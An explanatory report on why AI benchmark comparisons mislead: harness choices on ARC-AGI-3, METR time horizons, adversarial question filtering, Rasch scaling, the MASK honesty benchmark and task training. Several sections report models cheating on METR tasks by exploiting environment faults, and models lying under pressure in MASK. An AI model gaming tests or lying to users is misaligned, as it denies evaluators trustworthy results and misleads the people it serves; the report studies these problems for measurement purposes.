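The same model can get scores that differ by tens of points. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests of general reasoning, ran OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and reported two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that sends a model its prompts, gives it any tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can see.

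### Two harnesses for the same games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, infer the goal and plan their moves. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took, so a model loses points if it has to keep relearning how a game works.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes forward through a game, but it must choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer built for its own models. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison between developers.

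| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures are the best score on each harness, and they come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. The apparent effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Effort makes a large difference on the Standard harness, although low effort did worse than none. With the adapter, effort hardly matters because every score is close to the ceiling. The adapter runs were cheaper at every setting.

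### Common or tailored conditions

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve it. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reported these scores only for both changes together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

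ARC Prize uses a common harness because it wants to measure the model and not the engineering around it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to the news site The Decoder. Much of the first score was probably due to the people who built the harness.

OpenAI's changes were less specific than that. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but thought this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

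Testing models under identical conditions may still favour some of them. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had run Sol through an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. The Standard harness also favours models that take good notes. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense, which may explain part of its improvement over Sol. ARC Prize does not consider this a flaw, because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

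Scores from tailored conditions reflect both the model and its maker's memory management. They are more useful to a customer, who gets both, but they can't show how much of an improvement came from a better model. The same applies to tools. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in another harness, it described the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and noted that its human testers had no such help.

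The worst comparisons mix the two kinds of conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score with the adapter, 99.9%, to Sol's score on the Standard harness, 7.8%. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap falls from 92 points to 55. The claim that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2% has a similar fault. The 38.3% also came from the public games, where Sol scored higher than on the official set even with the old harness. ARC Prize's *Results* page still lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column without naming the harness.

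### What a grid would show

Researchers could separate the model's effect on the score from the harness's by running every model with every harness. The choice of harness wouldn't affect the ranking if each harness added the same number of points to every model's score, but the ranking can change if some models gain much more than others.

Later results supply part of such a grid. The Standard scores below come from Faisal's (2026) news article *ARC Prize 2026*, and the higher scores come from ARC Prize's results page.

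| Model | Standard | Higher published score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Claude leads on the Standard harness and GPT leads in the other column, but this doesn't show that GPT benefits more from tailored conditions, because Claude could gain at most 18.8 points. It gained 88% of that, while Gemini gained 95% of its possible improvement. The higher scores are all near the ceiling and within 2.5 points of one another, so they are weak evidence of which model is best. Faisal attributes the higher GPT and Gemini scores to provider adapters, but ARC Prize doesn't specify on its page which harness produced Claude's.

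Even with full labels, this would not be a complete grid, because each provider's adapter is a different harness. Researchers could probably give one developer's method of summarising old messages to another developer's model, but usually only the system that produced hidden reasoning can read it. They therefore can't fully determine how much of a high score comes from a good adapter and how much from a model that uses its adapter well.

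Tailoring a harness to a model doesn't always raise the model's score. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task the model completes half the time. In February 2026, METR compared its own general harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with Claude Code as with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR resampled the data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, a harness in which copies of the model propose and rate each action, in only 14.5% of samples.

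One likely reason is that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, although no user was present. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If so, using either as the common harness would favour one of the models.

As a compromise, METR usually chooses a suitable harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then measures performance on a separate, larger set, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Every model gets a similar search for a good harness, and because the final tasks are separate, lucky results on the practice tasks don't inflate the final score.

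Testing every model with every harness is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $358,500, or about $30,000 each. At that price, running ten models with four harnesses would cost $1.2 million, even if each combination were run only once. One run per combination isn't enough to distinguish a model that suits a particular harness from one that got lucky with it. Evaluations also take time, and METR needs at least one to two weeks for one evaluation of one model.

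### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scores can also change after the runs are over. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It is not how long the model can work alone. METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks, and each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve:

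log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored those runs:

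| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | What this assumes about an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | The model would have failed |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | It would have done as well as in its other runs |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | It would have succeeded |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a twelve-hour task. It solves the task honestly three times, fails twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR discards those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, it might have succeeded anywhere from 30% to 80% of the time. The 60% figure is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

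If the model cheats on all ten attempts, discarding them removes the task altogether. This happened with several of Sol's most informative long tasks. According to METR's January 2026 description, only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest.

Without the long tasks, estimating the time horizon requires extending the curve beyond the remaining data. If a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks, its time horizon is about 9 hours with a slope of 1, 22 hours with a slope of 0.5 and 67 hours with a slope of 0.3. Because the estimate is so sensitive to the slope, an interval can extend to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

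METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out the two higher figures. The lowest may be too low because Sol could have succeeded honestly in some of the runs that count as failures. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so another evaluator could use the same scoring rule and get a different figure. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

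Scoring every model by the same rule can still distort a comparison of their capabilities. If two models are equally capable but only one cheats, counting cheating as failure makes that one look less capable. That result is right for someone who needs a model that follows the rules, but someone who wants to know what the model could do if it tried honestly needs a different measurement.

### A correction that changed the trend

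The way scores are calculated can also affect models unequally, even when cheating isn't involved. In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that its curve-fitting software had included by mistake. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier language models less.

The same mistake raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Flattening a curve roughly pivots it around the tasks in the middle of the range, and a strong model's curve reaches 50% at longer tasks than these, while a weak model's reaches it at shorter ones. For example, if two hypothetical models succeed on 88% and 12% of one-hour tasks, reducing the slope from 0.8 to 0.75 raises the stronger model's time horizon from 12.1 to 14.2 hours and lowers the weaker model's from 5.0 to 4.2 minutes.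 The change for Claude Opus 4.6 was of similar size. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its original time horizon as about 14.5 hours, and METR's corrected figure is just under 12.

Such changes affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, which means they doubled every 3.5 months. If a correction lowered the last value in such a series by 20% and left the first unchanged, the growth would be 4.8-fold, and the doubling time would be 4.0 months.

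The shape of the curve still matters after the correction. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower and raised the estimate. METR also tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%, though the new estimates generally stayed within the original, very wide confidence intervals. Most of these curves lowered the estimates for the latest models and changed those for earlier models less, so the choice of curve can affect the apparent rate of progress as well as individual scores.

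## Comparing models on different questions

The choice of questions can favour some models even when every model gets the same harness and scoring rule. Adversarial filtering, a common way to make a benchmark harder, keeps only the questions that certain models get wrong. Suppose two equally able models each solve half of 1,000 questions, independently of each other. If researchers keep only the 500 questions that the first model failed, it scores 0% on them and the second scores about 50%.

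The gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the first model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 easier questions and a 10% chance of solving each of 500 harder ones. It will fail about 50 of the easier questions and 450 of the harder ones. If it answers those 500 again, it will get about 90 right, or 18%. A second model with the same chance of solving each question will also score about 18%, so the filter is fair to both models if the first model's score comes from the rerun. The unfairness comes from questions that are hard for the first model in particular.

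### Does filtering change the ranking?

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 models, all small by current standards, on four sets of language-understanding questions. It used a filter called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on the internal representations of the questions in one model, called the adversary. AFLite removes any question that enough of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few more questions drop out.

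Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left harder questions. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

The bias from the example above also occurs in real models. When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell in the ranking, often by several places, and never rose.

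Rankings also changed when the adversary was unrelated to the tested model, but these changes are weaker evidence of unfairness. On MNLI, the strongest filters left scores in a range of about ten points just above chance, where a few questions can change a model's rank. On the two multiple-choice sets, scores stayed further above chance, and the models that were stronger before filtering mostly stayed ahead.

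People can also filter questions as they write them. For the ANLI benchmark, crowd workers tried to write questions that would fool a particular model. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance. Phang and colleagues could check only two models this way, so they draw no strong conclusion from it.

Filtering also raises the share of doubtful questions. Five people had labelled each question in two of the sets, and they agreed less often on the questions that survived, especially after filtering with a strong adversary. Questions that people disagree on may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A question with a wrong answer key will usually survive because the scorer rejects the correct answer. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and all 20 survive, while the adversary solves 80% of the others, 216 questions remain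 and the share with wrong keys rises from 2% to about 9%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Phang and colleagues suggested that filtering with several adversaries might spread the disadvantage more evenly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used several models to filter questions for a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each question before its author could submit it. Two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, attempted the questions that had no images. If a question required a short exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed this screening and went to human reviewers.

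At launch, Phan and colleagues reported scores for four of the screening models and four others. All eight answered the text-only questions:

| Model | Screened the questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
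| o3-mini (high effort) | No | 13.4% |

The screening models scored above zero mainly because their answers vary and some guesses are correct. About 24% of the full set is multiple-choice, with at least five options per question, so random guessing on those questions alone could score up to 4.8% overall. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Some of o3-mini's lead over o1 may come from the screening, since o1 had already failed almost all of these questions once. DeepSeek-R1 led o1 by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance alone. But the screening can't explain the whole ranking, because Grok 2 wasn't used in it and still scored lower than three of the four models that were.

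Scores have risen a lot since. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 38.3%, GPT-5 25.3% and Grok 4 24.5%, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2026). By the middle of the year, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 53% on the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a secondary source. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

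The screening makes this progress look somewhat larger than it was, because some of the earliest scores come from models that the questions were selected to stump. Comparisons among newer models do not have this problem directly. But GPT-5 could still be at a disadvantage to Grok 4 if it shares some weaknesses with GPT-4o or o1, because those models were used to screen the questions and no earlier Grok model was. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored less than one point apart, so even a small disadvantage could have changed their order.

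Wrong answer keys will matter more as scores rise. After revising the questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. If all those answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. But some of the experts were probably mistaken, because reviewers sometimes missed a decades-old paper or other crucial fact that another reviewer knew about.

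### Putting easy and hard questions on one scale

Models that answer different questions are comparable if we know how much harder one set is than the other. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, while a model with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty −1. The weaker model gets the higher score because its questions are easier.

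The scores alone don't reveal this. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the 73% could equally come from a model of ability 2 on questions of difficulty 1. To settle which is right, both models have to answer some of the same questions, called anchor questions. Here are invented results for the two models:

| | Anchor questions | Own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 50% |
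| Model B | 50% | 73% |

Suppose the anchors are all equally hard, and call their difficulty 0. The log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), equal ability minus difficulty, so A's results on the anchors imply an ability of 1 and B's imply an ability of 0. A's other questions must then have a difficulty of 1, and B's a difficulty of −1.

This takes many anchors. With 20, the margin of error on the difference in ability would be about ±1.3, larger than the difference itself. With 500, it would be about ±0.26. If many other models have already answered all the questions, researchers can estimate each question's difficulty in advance and need fewer new answers.

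### When one ability isn't enough

The Rasch model makes a strong assumption. For any question, the log-odds for two models differ by

(ability of A − difficulty) − (ability of B − difficulty) = ability of A − ability of B

The difficulty cancels out, so the gap between two models must be the same on every question. Researchers can check this by calculating the gap separately for, say, mathematics and history. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a strict tradition, Rasch measurement theory, in which the data have to fit the statistical model. If a question doesn't fit, researchers reconsider the question rather than add a parameter.

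The assumption fails if the test requires several distinct abilities. If model A is better at mathematics and model B is better at history, A will look more able when the anchors are mathematical, and B will when they are historical. The calculation is correct in both cases, but a single number cannot describe either model's abilities.

Leaked questions cause a different problem. Suppose A and B both have an ability of 0, and the anchors have a difficulty of 0. If 40% of the anchors and their answers were in A's training data, A will get all of those right and half of the rest, or 70% overall. Its ability will appear to be 0.85. Any questions that only A answered will also appear 0.85 harder than they are, so the leak affects the estimates even for questions that never leaked. Anchors are particularly likely to leak because researchers have to reuse them.

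Some questions may also favour one family of models, perhaps because of the developer's training data. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares several ways to handle these differences. One common extension of the Rasch model multiplies ability by a number specific to each question. This lets some questions separate strong from weak models more sharply, but the extension still predicts that the more able model will do better on every question. LSIRM drops that restriction by giving each model and each question a position in a shared space. A model does better on questions close to it than its overall ability predicts, so a generally weaker model can have the advantage on some questions.

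Adversarial filtering creates this kind of exception by design. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are harder for o1 than for an equally able model that wasn't used in the screening. A Rasch analysis of the scores would therefore underestimate o1's ability unless it assigned the questions a separate difficulty for the screening models.

### Choosing questions for each model

Once researchers know how difficult the questions are, they can give each model the ones that best measure its ability. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes such an adaptive test. A new model first answers a few anchors of varying difficulty, which gives a rough estimate of its ability. A program then repeatedly picks the most informative remaining anchor and updates the estimate. The difficulties stay fixed unless the anchors don't cover the model's level and the program has to find new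 questions.

Under the Rasch model, the information in one answer is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. It is only 0.0475 when p is 95%, because the model will almost certainly succeed. A hundred questions with a 50% chance of success estimate a model's ability to within about ±0.4. The same precision would take about 530 questions with a 95% chance of success.

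In adaptive testing, as in the psychologists' staircase, every model ends up with a similar percentage correct, so models can only be compared by their estimated abilities. Any error in the fixed difficulties can affect some models more than others, because each model answers a different selection of questions. Adaptive testing can also use continuous scores instead of right-or-wrong answers, as *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) does.

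### Rating what a question demands

A Rasch analysis estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own successes and failures, so adding new models can change the estimates. Zhou and colleagues instead rate the questions by their content. Their General Scales include 11 for cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". They separately rate how hard it is to guess the answer.

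Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, they asked five people to rate a sample and agree on a value for each rating. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the agreed values at 0.86 on average.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If researchers added enough copies of the level-5 questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. In principle, two models could therefore be compared even if they had answered no questions in common.

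Measuring abilities on separate scales also shows differences that a single ability score would hide. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason before answering did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information.

A good test of whether the ratings capture difficulty is how well they predict success on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using only the ratings and that model's results. They measured AUROC, which here is how often a question the model solved got a higher prediction than one it failed. The average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The average calibration error was 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, respectively.

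A Llama model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but had a calibration error of 0.04. On new tasks, its score fell to 0.79 and its calibration error rose to 0.075. Predicting the model's average accuracy for every question would score 0.5, the chance level.

The drop on new benchmarks suggests that two questions with the same ratings can still differ in difficulty. The drop was largest for the reasoning models, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. The shortage also affects the ability estimates. To fit each curve, they added an artificial point with a success rate of zero at demand level 20 and gave it half of the total weight. The estimates for the strongest models, which exceed 5 on some scales, therefore depend considerably on an assumption about untested questions.

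The predictions were most accurate for GPT-4o, which was one of the 15 models and also rated the questions. The two comparison methods, which didn't use its ratings, also predicted GPT-4o best, so this is probably because it is a more predictable model rather than because it rates questions by how hard they are for itself.

Content ratings don't correct for adversarial filtering either. If the questions at every level of a scale are ones o1 has already failed, its estimated ability will be too low, however accurate the ratings are.

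### A different answer key for each model

Treating models differently can also make a comparison fairer. Many tests that developers describe as honesty tests check only whether a model's answers are true, so a model that knows more will look more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing each model's statements with that model's beliefs, defined as the answers it gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie.

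One of their propositions is about the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Two models playing a politician's press officer might both write that it was 3%. If the first also says 3% when asked neutrally, but the second says 11%, then the first is mistaken and only the second has lied.

The benchmark has 1,500 such cases, of which 1,000 are public. People wrote the prompts that pressure the model. Ren and colleagues then asked each model about the same fact three times without pressure and, for yes-or-no facts, added two indirect questions. A judge model extracted the claim from each response, and a program compared the claims. If the answers without pressure were inconsistent or showed no knowledge, the model had "no belief" and couldn't count as lying. Evasive answers under pressure didn't count as lies either.

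The method has some support. Human labels for 150 cases agreed with the automatic results 86.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. Their definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, which they tried to build into the scenarios but did not test for.

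Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but had lower honesty scores, meaning the share of cases without a lie (correlation −0.60). Models of similar accuracy could also differ widely in honesty. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were both accurate about 72% of the time, but Grok lied in 63% of cases and Llama in 28%.

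The exclusions explain part of the trend with size. A small model that knows very little will seldom lie, because it has few beliefs to contradict. The results for the Qwen2.5 family show how much this can matter. The last two columns follow from Ren and colleagues' figures:

| Parameters | Accurate | Lies | Honest | Neither | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
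| 0.5 billion | 21% | 15% | 16% | 69% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 29% | 27% | 26% | 47% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 47% | 34% | 31% | 36% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 39% | 29% | 32% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64% | 48% | 27% | 26% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 64% | 44% | 29% | 27% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66% | 49% | 23% | 28% | 68% |

The largest model lied in about three times as many cases as the smallest. Without the "neither" cases, the lying rate rises only from 49% for the smallest model to 68% for the largest. This comparison is imperfect because "neither" includes cases where a model evaded the question, possibly to avoid lying, as well as cases where it had no belief.

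Ren and colleagues made a better correction by removing only the cases where a model had no belief. The correlation between computing power and honesty remained negative but weakened, and it disappeared under a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. The evidence that larger models are less honest is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they are not more honest.

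Even the better correction leaves each model with a different set of questions, as in the studies that counted only answers a hint had changed. Suppose there are 100 well-known facts and 100 obscure ones, and every model lies about 30% of the well-known facts it has beliefs about and 60% of the obscure ones. A small model has beliefs about 80 of the well-known facts and 10 of the obscure ones, while a large model has beliefs about all 100 well-known facts and 80 of the obscure ones.

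| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Lies as a share of all 200 cases | 15% | 39% |
| Lies as a share of cases with a belief | 33% | 43% |
| Lies about well-known facts with a belief | 30% | 30% |
| Lies about obscure facts with a belief | 60% | 60% |

The correction removes more than half of the gap, but the remaining ten points still come only from what the models know. Ren and colleagues interpret their own corrected result similarly, suggesting that larger models more often respond dishonestly about the additional facts they know.

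Comparing two models only on facts about which both have a belief would remove this difference. But if one model is very small, most of the cases would drop out, and the rest would mainly concern well-known facts. Another option is to use scenarios whose prompts supply the facts, so that every model has the same information. MASK includes such scenarios, but Ren and colleagues report results for each scenario type only as averages across models, so readers can't tell from them whether larger models lie more when knowledge is equal.

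## Designs that isolate one variable

In all eight cases, the models differed in something besides the property under study. The table lists that difference, its effect on the comparison and the check that revealed it.

| Case | What else varied | Direction of the error | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of open-ended answers | Whether a model offers one answer or a menu | Models that write menus looked more varied | Counting only the first answer |
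| Predicting one's own answers | Similarity between predictor and target | Similarity could pass for self-knowledge | Comparing nearly identical models |
| Describing one's own tendencies | How much behaviour all models share | Overstated self-knowledge | Asking about AI agents in general |
| Faithfulness of written reasoning | Accuracy without any reasoning | Larger models looked less faithful | Comparing the scores with accuracy |
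| Judges favouring their own answers | Ability to recognise a bad answer | Small judges looked the most biased | Substituting another model's losing answer |
| Confidence in one's answers | How easy each model's mistakes are to spot | Probably favoured less accurate models | Comparing the scores with accuracy |
| Scores on ARC-AGI-3 | The harness | Widened one model's lead from 55 to 92 points | Using one harness for both models |
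| Filtered benchmarks | Which model filtered the questions | Related models fell in the ranking | Filtering again with other models |

Researchers have to control the other factor, either in the experiment or in the analysis. Trusting every reported gap a little less doesn't help, because some of these errors created a difference and others hid one.

### Changing one thing within a single model

Comparing a model with itself keeps its size, developer and original training the same. A researcher can vary the temperature, the prompt or the amount of further training and see whether the score changes. But one change can affect several factors.

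A researcher might lower a model's temperature to make its answers more predictable and see how this affects its self-predictions, but this can also change its accuracy on the questions. If a model gives a one-word answer with probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at a temperature of T is proportional to p^(1/T). A model that chooses among three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time at a temperature of 1 will choose them about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time at 0.5. If the most common answer is right on 80% of the questions and the second most common is right on the rest, accuracy rises from 54% to 67%. Questions without right answers avoid this side effect. The researcher should also lower the temperature only when the model answers the questions, because otherwise its predictions will change too.

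Changing a prompt can have side effects too. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to increase variety, they also got more responses that fit no identifiable idea.

The remedy is to measure the other factors before and after the change, including those that should have stayed the same. After Blandfort and Pawar trained their models to describe the models' bias towards answering yes, they measured that bias again and found that it had changed.

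Researchers can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Successive checkpoints have nearly everything in common, but later ones have been trained on more data and are more capable. Researchers can therefore tell that a property changes during training, but not whether it would have changed without the gain in capability.

An experiment within one model shows what effect a factor can have, but not how much of the difference between two released models comes from that factor.

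### Giving every model the same preparation

Some models have been trained on the kind of task a benchmark uses, and others haven't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It doesn't require seeing test questions. A developer may include question-and-answer data in pretraining, or choose training data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, so they gave every model the same training on the task instead of trying to detect it.

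They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention this kind of practice around then. To allow for the cost of training, they fitted

accuracy = chance level + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is pretraining compute, the number of calculations in a model's original training, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

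They then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems, and tested it again. The older models improved far more. A second analysis, with a more flexible curve for compute, split the newer models' advantage into a part that came from task training and a part that remained when all models had the same training:

| Newer models' advantage, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
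|---|---|---|
| Before equal training | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Part due to task training | 7.1 | 16.8 |
| Remaining at equal training, with 95% margin | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 6.3 |

The margins are calculated from the published standard errors. The MMLU result is quite precise, but on GSM8K, newer models could still have a real advantage of several points.

The researchers did not prepare all the models in quite the same way. The Qwen 2 models and four others, all of them newer, became less accurate after training, so they trained these with a learning rate ten times lower. (The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.) This difference could have affected the comparison, so they checked by choosing the best of five learning rates for each newer model and leaving the older models unchanged. The newer models' advantage on MMLU moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

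A further experiment supports the explanation that newer models had received more task training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models and gave copies of them one round of task training. The copies outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models had outperformed older ones. The gap disappeared when the copies and the originals both received further training.

The other experiment changed only the format of the questions. Normally, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag don't show the model the list of options, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability. In this format, newer models had no detectable advantage. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models had a large advantage. Switching MMLU to the format without listed options removed their advantage there. Leaked test questions would probably have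 helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to be better at answering multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

Equal training also changed the evidence on emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain scale. On MMLU, older models scored near chance up to about 10²² calculations, roughly the compute of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After the models were trained on 64,000 examples, accuracy began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ calculations, a seventeenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variance, up from 63%. The sudden rise therefore looks largely like a floor effect, in which small models could not handle the format well enough to show what they knew. The rise on MMLU was still sharp when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score instead of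 accuracy, so the earlier explanation that accuracy gives no credit for a near miss does not seem to explain it.

This design assumes that the shared training is long enough, and close enough to the test, for earlier practice to stop mattering. The assumption held less clearly on five harder benchmarks. The newer models' advantage almost vanished on two of them and shrank by 40% on a third, where the remainder was no longer statistically significant. On MMLU Pro and the hardest MATH problems, it shrank by only 19% and 33%. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the remaining advantage fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. They suspect that more relevant practice would close the gap further. Newer models may also really be better at these tasks, since two thirds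 of the 2.4-point advantage remained.

### What happens to the rankings

Equal training moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moved 21 places. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) asked whether equal training also makes the rankings from different benchmarks agree. They trained each of 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models.

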